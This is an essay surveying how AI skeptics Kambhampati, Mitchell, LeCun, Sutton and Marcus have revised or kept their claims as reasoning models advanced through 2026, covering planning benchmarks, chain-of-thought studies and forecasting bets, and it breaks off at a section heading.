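With random strings, o1-preview solved 37.3% of the problems, while earlier models had scored zero. That is hard to explain if the model was only looking up familiar plans. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had up to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. It also cost $42 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer.

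The group had called earlier models approximate retrievers, but it at once described o1 as seeming to be an "approximate reasoner". In an October follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) credited o1 with abilities like "System 2", the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. They guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning much as the program AlphaGo searched through moves in Go.

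They also began to insist that a proper evaluation should count cost, efficiency and guarantees of correctness, which the original benchmark had not measured. It is only partly fair to accuse them of raising the standard because a model had just scored 97.8%, since the mystery version dated from before o1 and o1 failed nearly half of it. They also had a good reason to start measuring cost, because o1 was the first model they had tested that used more computation on some problems than on others.

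### Does the written working matter?

The group next studied the text that reasoning models write before they answer. It is hard to check whether pages of ordinary English amount to valid reasoning, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes. They trained small networks from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. The training data for one network contained only mazes and their solutions. For another, it also included, before each solution, the step-by-step record of A*, a standard search algorithm. For a third, the researchers swapped these records so that each maze came with the record of a different maze.

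On new mazes of the same type, the network trained on solutions alone found a valid path 10% of the time. Adding correct search records to the training raised this to 79.9%, and adding swapped records raised it to 83.3%. The researchers tested another pair of networks on a type of maze absent from their training. The network trained with correct records scored 62.1%, and the one trained with swapped records scored 95.4%.

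Reinforcement learning did not restore the link between a model's working and its answers. It raised the accuracy of one network, previously trained on correct records, from 56.2% to 89.1% on the type of maze it was trained on, but the share of its correct answers that followed from valid working fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing*, which the group presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, concludes that nobody should treat such text as a record of thought. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the text works more like an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand it. They think reading it as a record of thought is harmful as well as mistaken. In one of their studies, people who saw a model's working were more likely to accept its answer, even when the answer was wrong.

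The maze results show that written working can help a model even when it is unrelated to the problem at hand, but they don't establish that the working of large reasoning models is equally unrelated. The maze networks learned to imitate search records that the researchers supplied, whereas a model like R1-Zero writes its own working, and training reinforces whatever tends to precede a right answer. The group got broadly similar results when it fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters, so the effect isn't confined to tiny networks. The experiments address why written working helps and set no limit on ability, since the network trained on swapped records solved 99.5% of its mazes after reinforcement learning.

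### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published a more direct challenge to the abilities of reasoning models, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025). The researchers chose puzzles that they could make harder in small steps without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. The other puzzles used checkers, blocks and river crossings.

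Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with closely related models that answer without extended reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, and the researchers concluded that extended reasoning had only delayed the collapse.

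Critics replied within weeks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the test mistook limits on how much a model can write for an inability to reason, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty. Its human author credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also blamed the experimental set-up.

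The objection about length is strong for the Tower of Hanoi, because the method is simple and only the number of moves grows. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. It will complete seven disks (127 moves) without error in 88% of attempts, ten disks (1,023 moves) in 36%, and twelve disks (4,095 moves) in fewer than 2%. A graph of these scores would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move had not changed.

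This also bears on the finding that seemed most damaging, recounted by Khan and colleagues, that models given the correct algorithm still failed at about the same number of disks. The algorithm should have helped if the trouble was planning. It made little difference, as would be expected if the models were making mistakes while carrying out hundreds of steps or running out of output space. The failure is still a real weakness, since a short program can follow the same algorithm perfectly.

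### Planning tests in 2026

By 2026 models could produce much longer solutions. In July 2026 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*) that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that were now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards did not have the problem. OpenAI makes those models, and Bubeck gave the magazine no scores, but independent evidence is consistent with his account.

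In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new problems of eight kinds, which they wrote based on an international planning competition. They later extended the study to models from 2026. The block-stacking problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's standard set. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In one version, the researchers replaced all the names in the problems with random strings, as Kambhampati's group had done.

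| System | Solved, plain | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a planning program) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps, longer than the solution to a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the plain problems than Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition, which had 30 minutes per problem. Gemini solved only 14 fewer problems when they were disguised. Its working showed that it often recognised the original puzzle in four of the eight kinds of problem, including block stacking, and never did in the other four. Its score fell by seven problems in each group, so recognising an old puzzle doesn't seem to explain its success.

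Planning programs still have some advantages. They solve many of these problems in seconds on a single processor, and they remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan. Gemini also solved only 16 of the 45 planetary rover routing problems, while the best planning program solved 34. But on disguised problems, which Kambhampati's group had used to tell planning from retrieval, a language model now performs almost as well as a planning program.

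### What Kambhampati dropped, narrowed and kept

Kambhampati no longer maintains that LLMs cannot produce working plans by themselves, though he never explicitly withdrew the claim. In 2024 his group kept it for ordinary LLMs and treated o1 as a different kind of model. But by July 2026 he was telling Quanta Magazine that reasoning models are LLMs with more specific training and "no extra magic". If he is right, the claim that "LLMs can't plan" must also apply to reasoning models, and the 2026 results contradict it.

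He has narrowed his claim about retrieval. In the same interview he still used the phrase "approximate retrieval", but placed it between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. That concedes more than he did in early 2024 but less than his group did that autumn, when it called o1 a reasoner. DeepSeek's published training method may have contributed to this partial retreat from the autumn position, since it contained nothing like the AlphaGo-style search that the group had imagined inside o1. His present view is much harder to test. If models only retrieved, they should fail on disguised problems, but it isn't clear what a system between retrieving and reasoning should fail on.

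He still thinks people should rely on outside checks of a model's answer and give no weight to how sensible its working looks. He also thinks models usually learn only enough examples of a task's steps to imitate them up to some length, rather than learning the algorithm itself. He calls this limit an "inference horizon". In his view, Apple's experiment showed this limit, and newer models have extended it, though unevenly. This seems to explain the Apple results better than either a fundamental barrier or a mere artefact.

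Kambhampati said "We are in wondrous times" about OpenAI's May 2026 solution to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. He gave no date for human-level AI in the interview. His objections don't imply one either, because a system could reach that level by a process he would still call retrieval.

### Right answers by the wrong rule

Mitchell's experiments concern abstraction, the ability to see what different situations have in common. One of the oldest tests uses strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people say ijl. One group reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched people on such puzzles. Others then altered the puzzles, for instance by reordering the alphabet, and found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse while people did as well as before. Martha Lewis and Mitchell published one of these studies in 2025, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 both predate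 o1.

Mitchell's group also uses ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles that have the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but are easier. Each is built around one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell and two colleagues, November 2023) concluded that a large gap in basic abstract reasoning remained between people and the best AI systems.

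Two years later, the gap in scores had closed for puzzles presented as text. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), with Mitchell as senior author, asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce the output grid for each puzzle and state the rule in words. The team then judged by hand whether the rule was the one the designers intended, a different rule that happened to fit the examples, or wrong.

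In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often and take the one with the second-smallest code number. The rule fit the examples and gave the right answer, but the code numbers are arbitrary labels, and a person looking at the colours would not think of it.

The next table gives results for models that could run Python code and used medium reasoning effort. People saw the puzzles only as images.

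| Solver | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | – | 73% | about 7% |

The last column covers text puzzles for the models and image puzzles for people. On text, o3 scored slightly higher than people did on images, but more than a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule other than the intended one. On image puzzles, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, so its score there understated how often it found the intended rule.

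The human figure is less certain than the others. The team could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers. People would have been level with o3 if all of those rules had been bad, though that is unlikely. People also saw no code numbers that could mislead them, and nobody has tested whether they would take similar shortcuts if they had to work from grids of digits. As Kambhampati's work would suggest, a model's stated rule also may not be how it solved the puzzle. Beger and colleagues checked this as far as they could and found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined.

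Even with these reservations, the study gives good reason not to treat an ARC score as a direct measure of humanlike abstraction. But o3 gave the intended rule with most of its correct answers, so the study is poor evidence that reasoning models lack that ability. Beger and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2025 and added no newer ones when they revised the paper in October 2026. By then, models had mastered the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules, so models may have got better at finding general rules as well as right answers, though nobody compared Astra's rules with those of human players.

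### Mitchell in 2026

In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, a Quanta Magazine interview released in July 2026, Mitchell said she "never would've dreamed" that training models on huge amounts of human language and images could lead this far. The host reminded her that about five years earlier she had said machines seemed unable to transfer their brilliance beyond the field they had trained in. She replied that she had been talking about a program that played a single Atari game. She said models trained on nearly everything may not need to transfer anything, and that outsiders can't tell which problems are new to the models. She also accepted that joining two distant areas of mathematics to solve the unit distance problem was creative.

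Mitchell still questions what such successes imply for everything else. In April, in the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), she said that cognitive scientists think of intelligence as much broader than solving tasks. In July she gave the example of radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. Ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists, because the job involves far more than reading scans. She gave no date for AGI.

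She also wondered whether AI's success in mathematics would turn out like Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. The comparison is weaker than it would have been a few years ago, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas OpenAI described the system that solved the unit distance problem as a general-purpose reasoning model.

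## Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton: the case for holding firm

LeCun and Sutton still think that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. The best argument for their position is that most of the models' striking results come from proofs, programs and puzzles, where the rules are fixed and a machine can check the answer. LeCun's main doubt is about the physical world, and Sutton's is about learning on the job, so these results are only weak evidence against either of them.

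LeCun also had a mathematical argument, however, and it applied to long answers on any subject. Reasoning models do bear on that one.

### Errors that multiply

An autoregressive model writes one token at a time and bases each choice on the tokens it has already written. Nearly all LLMs work this way. In a 2023 thread, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun defined $e$ as the probability that a token leaves the "tree" of correct answers. If every token carries the same independent risk, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

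$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this comes to about 0.004%, or one answer in 23,000. LeCun accepted that training could reduce $e$ but said it could not remove the problem, and that solving it would require non-autoregressive models.

The algebra is sound. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, locates the real question in two assumptions, that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. Suppose a model still slips on 1% of tokens but notices and repairs most of its slips. Its chance of a correct answer then depends heavily on the share it repairs:

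| Share of errors repaired | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

If 99.9% of errors are repaired, a model that would almost certainly fail at 1,000 tokens will almost certainly succeed. But its chance of success still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly, and at 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, it fails more often than not.

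Reasoning models do make such repairs. R1-Zero learned to go back over its own steps while remaining autoregressive. A wrong line in its working did not spoil the final answer if the model later corrected it. In LeCun's terms, that line never left the tree, so $e$ should count only the mistakes from which a model fails to recover. The formula does not specify how common those mistakes are or require their rate to stay constant across tokens. GPT-5 wrote a 1,729-step plan. If each step had carried a 1% risk of ruining the plan, the chance of getting through them all would have been about 3 in 100 million.

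Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question whether every token carries the same risk. They cite measurements suggesting that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. These "key" tokens, such as a factual claim or a logical connective, carry most of the risk, while grammar and nearby words more or less settle the rest. For an answer with $k$ key tokens, they estimate

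$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \, (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% risk of error, and the other tokens are safe, the answer is right 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk. But accuracy still falls exponentially as answers get longer if key tokens remain 9% of the text. To avoid this, the number of key tokens has to grow more slowly than the length of the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, but they have not measured this, and they describe their account as a synthesis of other people's findings.

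Part of LeCun's argument still holds for long, repetitive tasks. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek R1 on tasks such as arithmetic. They attribute wrong answers to small errors that add up until they cross a threshold. These errors arise in the attention mechanism, which controls how much each earlier token influences the next one. A formula with only two adjustable numbers matched the fall in accuracy on most tasks as they became more complex. They offer this explanation as an alternative to the Apple researchers' idea that reasoning collapses.

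LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence of errors was a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Even so, he told a seminar at New York University on 10 September 2025, a year after o1 came out, that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. His argument gives good reason to worry about very long tasks, but it never justified expecting LLMs to fail at difficult proofs and programs. Developers have made long answers much more reliable without giving up autoregression.

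### A child's eyes and the internet's text

More recently LeCun has relied on a comparison between the text that trains an LLM and what a small child sees. He repeated it in an interview that a Chinese technology site covered on 30 November 2026, in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to between 20 and 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second. Taking the higher figure for text,

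$$30 \times 10^{12} \times 3 \text{ bytes} = 90 \text{ terabytes}$$

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ terabytes}$$

LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The comparison corrects the common belief that LLMs have had vastly more data to learn from than any person, but it doesn't justify the word "never". Bytes measure the size of a signal, not how much anyone can learn from it. Most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats what reached it the second before, whereas people tend to write things down because they are worth knowing. People blind from birth reach full human intelligence without any of those 115 terabytes, although they still learn by touching things and moving around. If the amount of data were what mattered, nearly equal totals would suggest nearly equal results.

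LeCun's comparison between the data a child receives through vision and the data in text has also weakened. In March 2024, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he assumed 20 megabytes a second for vision and about 10 trillion tokens of text. At three bytes a token, the child received almost 40 times as much data as the text contained. With a lower estimate for vision and a larger body of text, the factor is now about 1.3. His conclusion has stayed the same, which suggests that it depends mainly on his view that text leaves out most of what people know about space, force and cause, and never depended much on the totals.

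AI companies could accept the conclusion without changing course, because a forecast about text alone has little bearing on what they are building. Leading models already take in images, and reinforcement learning gives them feedback that is not in any text.

### The house cat and the world model

In July 2026 LeCun said that no robot was as smart as a house cat. This is the hardest of his points to answer, because no written test score can settle it. He made a similar comparison in Seoul on 12 October, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere without human help. He granted that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics. He said this was because these involve predictable sequences, while most of what happens in the physical world is much harder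 to predict than language.

The comparison with the teenager leaves out how much she learned before her few hours of practice. She comes to her first lesson after 16 years of seeing and moving, which is at least four times the visual data in LeCun's own calculation. LeCun would probably agree, since he wants machines to acquire the same sort of background before they learn particular skills. Current robots do seem to lack it, but the example doesn't rule out a language model as one part of a robot that has it.

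Language models can also form simple world models, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Those games are very different from a physical setting such as a kitchen, so the result doesn't refute LeCun's point about the physical world. But it is evidence against any broader claim that LLMs cannot predict the effects of their actions.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs to build world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes the company as a $1.03 billion bet against LLMs. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he explained the decision at the RAISE summit in July 2026, where he again presented LLMs as a dead end.

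His preferred design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In outline, training works like this:

1. One network turns an observation, such as a few frames of video, into a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. Another network does the same for the frames that follow.
3. A third network, the predictor, tries to get from the earlier summary to the later one, and training reduces the gap between its prediction and the real summary.

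The system can learn that a glass falling off a table will break without having to draw the next frame or predict where each splinter lands. The networks could give every scene the same summary, which would make the predictions always correct but useless, so the training needs an extra rule to keep the summaries different. If the predictor also takes a proposed action as an input, a robot can try out several actions inside the model and pick the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

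Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 supported JEPA's training target but showed that current models were still brittle. Neither finding shows whether a robot built on JEPA would come closer to a cat's abilities than one built on a language model.

### Which of LeCun's predictions have held

Some of LeCun's past claims were specific enough to check. In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Yann LeCun*, he used the example of an object on a table. Everyone knows that if you push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explained this, so no model trained on text would ever learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". By 2023, chatbots were answering this question and others like it correctly. The information LeCun had said was missing from text was evidently there, though a system that gives the right answer might still be very bad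 at carrying a tray.

LeCun's doubts about machines in the physical world have held up much better. When he spoke in Seoul, no car could yet drive itself everywhere, and no robot could do a new household task without training. His forecast about human-level AI is still open. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 that it would take at least a decade and probably much more (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The reports of his remarks in October and November 2026 give no new date.

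LeCun has also taken a firm position on reasoning models. *EP20* (2025), a podcast page from December, quotes him as saying that the plan to reach superintelligence with more LLM training, more synthetic data and new kinds of reinforcement learning is "just never going to work". Kambhampati's group could at first treat o1 as a new kind of system to which their old claims did not apply. LeCun's forecast is more useful because it does not leave room for that exception.

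The only visible change in LeCun's position is in his examples of what models cannot do. In 2022 he cited intuitive physics, and he now cites driving and housework. His explanation has changed little. In October 2026 he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

But LeCun's explanation of why mathematics turned out to be easier is unconvincing, because nobody could have predicted the solution to the unit distance problem by extending a familiar sequence. Sutton has a better explanation.

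### Sutton on learning from experience

*The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton's 2019 essay, argues that general methods that use growing computing power, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Many people took the success of LLMs as confirmation. In September 2025 Sutton told Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that LLMs fit the lesson only in part, because they use enormous computation but also depend on an enormous amount of human writing. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

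Sutton uses "experience" to mean a continuing stream of actions, observations and rewards. For example, a squirrel that jumps for a bird feeder and misses will jump differently next time. In pretraining, an LLM learns to imitate text that people wrote, which teaches it what people would say but not what would happen. Sutton doesn't accept that predicting the next word is a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argues, no answer is better than any other, so the model can't learn during a conversation that it was wrong.

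Sutton told Patel that mathematics is different because a system can have the goal of finding a proof and already knows what each permitted step does. In the physical world, it has to learn the consequences of its actions. This explains why AI systems could produce proofs before they could do housework, but it doesn't imply that proofs are predictable.

Sutton's other complaint is that developers stop training a model before they release it. With his former student Khurram Javed, he defends a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. No company could therefore teach a system in advance how a particular office works or what a particular client likes. An employee learns these things in the first few months, and Sutton thinks a machine has to learn them on the job too, by changing its weights.

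### How much reinforcement learning supplies

Patel replied that reasoning models already have a goal, which is to get the answer right. Imitating human text first makes a model good enough to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then builds on those successes. For this reason, Patel (2025) called pretraining a useful prior, or starting point, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he added that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other and not opposites.

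Sutton had rejected this in the interview, saying that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at some truth and that pretraining contains no truth to check a guess against. But the results favour Patel, because R1-Zero made its large gains by building on a pretrained network, whether or not its content counts as prior knowledge. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, reported by 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, Sutton cited Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as evidence that learning from experience works. AlphaProof does learn by trying to prove things, but it also supports Patel's view because it starts from a language model already trained on text and code.

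Patel conceded that this kind of learning is very inefficient. A model learns only about one bit from each attempt, even if the attempt runs to tens of thousands of tokens. More exactly, if a model succeeds with probability $p$, the news of success or failure carries an average of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit when half the attempts succeed, about 0.8 when a quarter do, and nothing when all of them fail. DeepSeek's method also applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt, so the one good idea and the pages of wasted effort around it get equal credit.

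Sutton helped invent a more efficient technique, temporal difference learning. The system continually predicts the outcome and learns from each change in its prediction. Suppose a chess program puts its chance of winning at 50%, captures a knight, and then puts it at 70%. The 20-point increase reinforces the capture before the game ends. Sutton also wants the system to learn a model of the world from everything it observes, so the reward would be a small part of what it learns from.

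He was less convincing when he told Patel that an LLM is never surprised by what happens and makes no changes because of it. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that this is no longer true of how models behave, though it is still true of their weights. A person who had learned a game would still know it the next day, but what Astra learned existed only in its written reasoning, which is why it did so much worse under the harness that kept only its notes.

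### Sutton's later statements

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, programmer John Carmack's AI company, and started Oak Lab with Javed (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). They want to build a trillion-parameter network that keeps learning as it runs and uses about 20 watts. The lab is named after OaK, a design in which every component keeps learning. Sutton presented it in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025).

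The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old knowledge when it trains on something new. Sutton called this "totally curable" in a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His remedy gives each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives, and keeps adding units with random weights for the network to learn with. Javed said that developers could not simply add the method to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch.

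On the same podcast Sutton called LLMs "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and estimated that fluent language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". This was not a new concession, since he had already told Patel in 2025 that the success of neural networks at language surprised him. When Sutton insisted that the weights of LLM assistants never change, the podcast's hosts pointed to the coding company Cursor, which updates models using data from its users. Javed accepted that this was continual learning, but called it inefficient because it pools data from thousands of people and cannot teach one person's copy something specific. Javed's answer weakens the case for starting again, because if pooled updates count, the companies have begun to do what Sutton asks and may be able to improve on it gradually.

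Two years of reasoning models have evidently not led Sutton to expect an earlier date for understanding intelligence. *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (金, 2026) reports that on 19 July 2026 he gave a 10% chance that people would understand intelligence at a deep level by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2040. He had earlier given 25% for 2030, though the drop may only reflect the shorter time remaining. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports that in a talk the same day, he said that nobody could build OaK yet and that AGI might be 5, 10 or even 20 years away.

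In that talk, Sutton also criticised people who treat a world model as a simulator of low-level physics. He said a proper world model should be able to answer questions such as whether taking a certain job would make you happy. LeCun's JEPA partly avoids this criticism because its summaries are supposed to leave out low-level detail. But LeCun starts with the physical world, whereas Sutton wants an agent to discover its own abstractions in any world.

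Sutton told reporters that the previous eight years had disappointed him because the field had concentrated on human data, though he thought AI agents were now reopening the way to learning from experience. 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, also records his prediction that within eight years this approach would be as widely accepted as LLMs are today. He may well be right about that and still be wrong about LLMs. If a company gets a pretrained language model to keep learning at work, experience will matter as much as he says, but the language model will have been a good starting point.

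## Gary Marcus and whether progress is confined to checkable problems

Sutton thinks AI produced proofs before it could do housework because the rules of mathematics are known in advance. Marcus thinks the reason is that a computer can check a proof. In his view, AI companies have found methods that work very well when a machine can verify the answer but will help much less in medicine, business or robotics, where a machine usually can't. He can therefore accept each new mathematical result and still doubt that human-level AI is near.

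### From multiplication to o3

In October 2023 the argument was still about arithmetic. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a 2-billion-parameter model that got many long multiplications wrong even after researchers had trained it on 50 million worked calculations. He concluded that language models do not "truly understand multiplication", however much data they train on.

OpenAI demonstrated o3 fourteen months later. The next day, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, Marcus called its best results "truly impressive", naming ARC and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But OpenAI had shown o3 only on mathematics, programming and ARC-style puzzles, where a company can generate huge numbers of practice problems in advance. Marcus had seen "zero evidence" that o3 could work reliably in open-ended domains. He bet that it would be reliable on some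 kinds of problems but not others.

That wager has broadly held up, since reasoning models improved fastest in mathematics and programming. It is also hard to lose, because he didn't list the kinds of problems or say how long the difference in progress would last.

Marcus has been more definite when offering bets. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, June 2022) challenged Musk over his optimism about AGI. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered him another bet in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor proposed raising it to $10 million. Musk didn't accept the bet, which Marcus would have won.

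### The bet with Miles Brundage

Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, did accept a bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which he and Marcus published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks.

A panel of judges will decide what is technically feasible at a modest cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, so a system does not fail a task merely because nobody has tried it. The bet allows some tailoring, but ten separate systems would not count. The two men left out robotics, so the bet does not test LeCun's doubts about the physical world.

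| Task, shortened | Can a machine check it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Mostly not | Open |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | Mostly not | Open |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality with no invented facts | Partly | Open; facts are easier to check than quality |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Yes | Close; GPT-6 Astra beat the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, but those are small grid games |
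| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Partly | Open; a program can look up a case but not judge persuasiveness |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Partly | Open; passing tests does not prove that no bugs remain |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | No | Open |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | No | Open |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help | Depends on the field | Arguable; the judges would have to accept a mathematical result |
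| Turn written proofs into a form a computer can check | Yes | Probably feasible; GPT-6 Astra did this for a Millennium Prize proof in 17 hours |

The last task requires success on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or that a short amount of extra reading would connect to them.

Marcus wrote in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may be true, but the judges have to decide whether AI could do them at a reasonable cost, and it already looks as if it could for games and proofs. Those are also the tasks that a machine can check most easily, as we would expect if his argument is right. But this supports him less than it seems to, because checkable tasks are also the ones on which researchers publish clear results.

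The bet is harder for Brundage to win than a threshold of eight out of ten suggests. Three of the ten tasks are to produce a prizewinning book, a prizewinning screenplay and a major discovery. A system that completed the other seven would still need one of these. The discovery looks the most likely of the three, so the outcome may depend on whether the judges count a mathematical result as a scientific discovery.

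The odds also don't show what Marcus expects, and a note attached to the bet warns readers not to infer his beliefs from them. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needs a 10 in 11 chance of winning, about 91%, to break even. Marcus could think Brundage quite likely to win and still find the terms attractive. Both men have also promised to donate their own sum whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. In early 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

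Marcus has also made predictions for 2029, listed in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. He predicts that driverless taxis will operate in fewer than half of the world's cities with over 100,000 people, which can be checked precisely. Other predictions are open to interpretation, such as that there will be "plenty of jobs" in which human experts far outclass AI.

### Claiming vindication from GPT-6 Astra

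On 3 September 2026, the day ARC Prize published Astra's results, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He also found the results "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI with symbolic world models, which represent a situation with explicit symbols and rules, and Astra was now writing down compact rules for each game and using them to plan.

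Marcus has a good case that explicit symbols are useful for this kind of problem. But Astra's success is awkward for a critic of language models, because Astra apparently built its symbolic models in its own written reasoning. If a language model can learn to do that through training, developers may not need to design a separate symbolic component. OpenAI has not explained how Astra works in enough detail to settle the question. Marcus complained about this in the same post, so he should have been more cautious about claiming vindication.

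Marcus's forecast stayed the same. He expected Astra to perform best in verifiable domains and to have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. He called the post very tentative and said nobody yet knew how robust Astra's new ability was.

### How the Riemann proof was made

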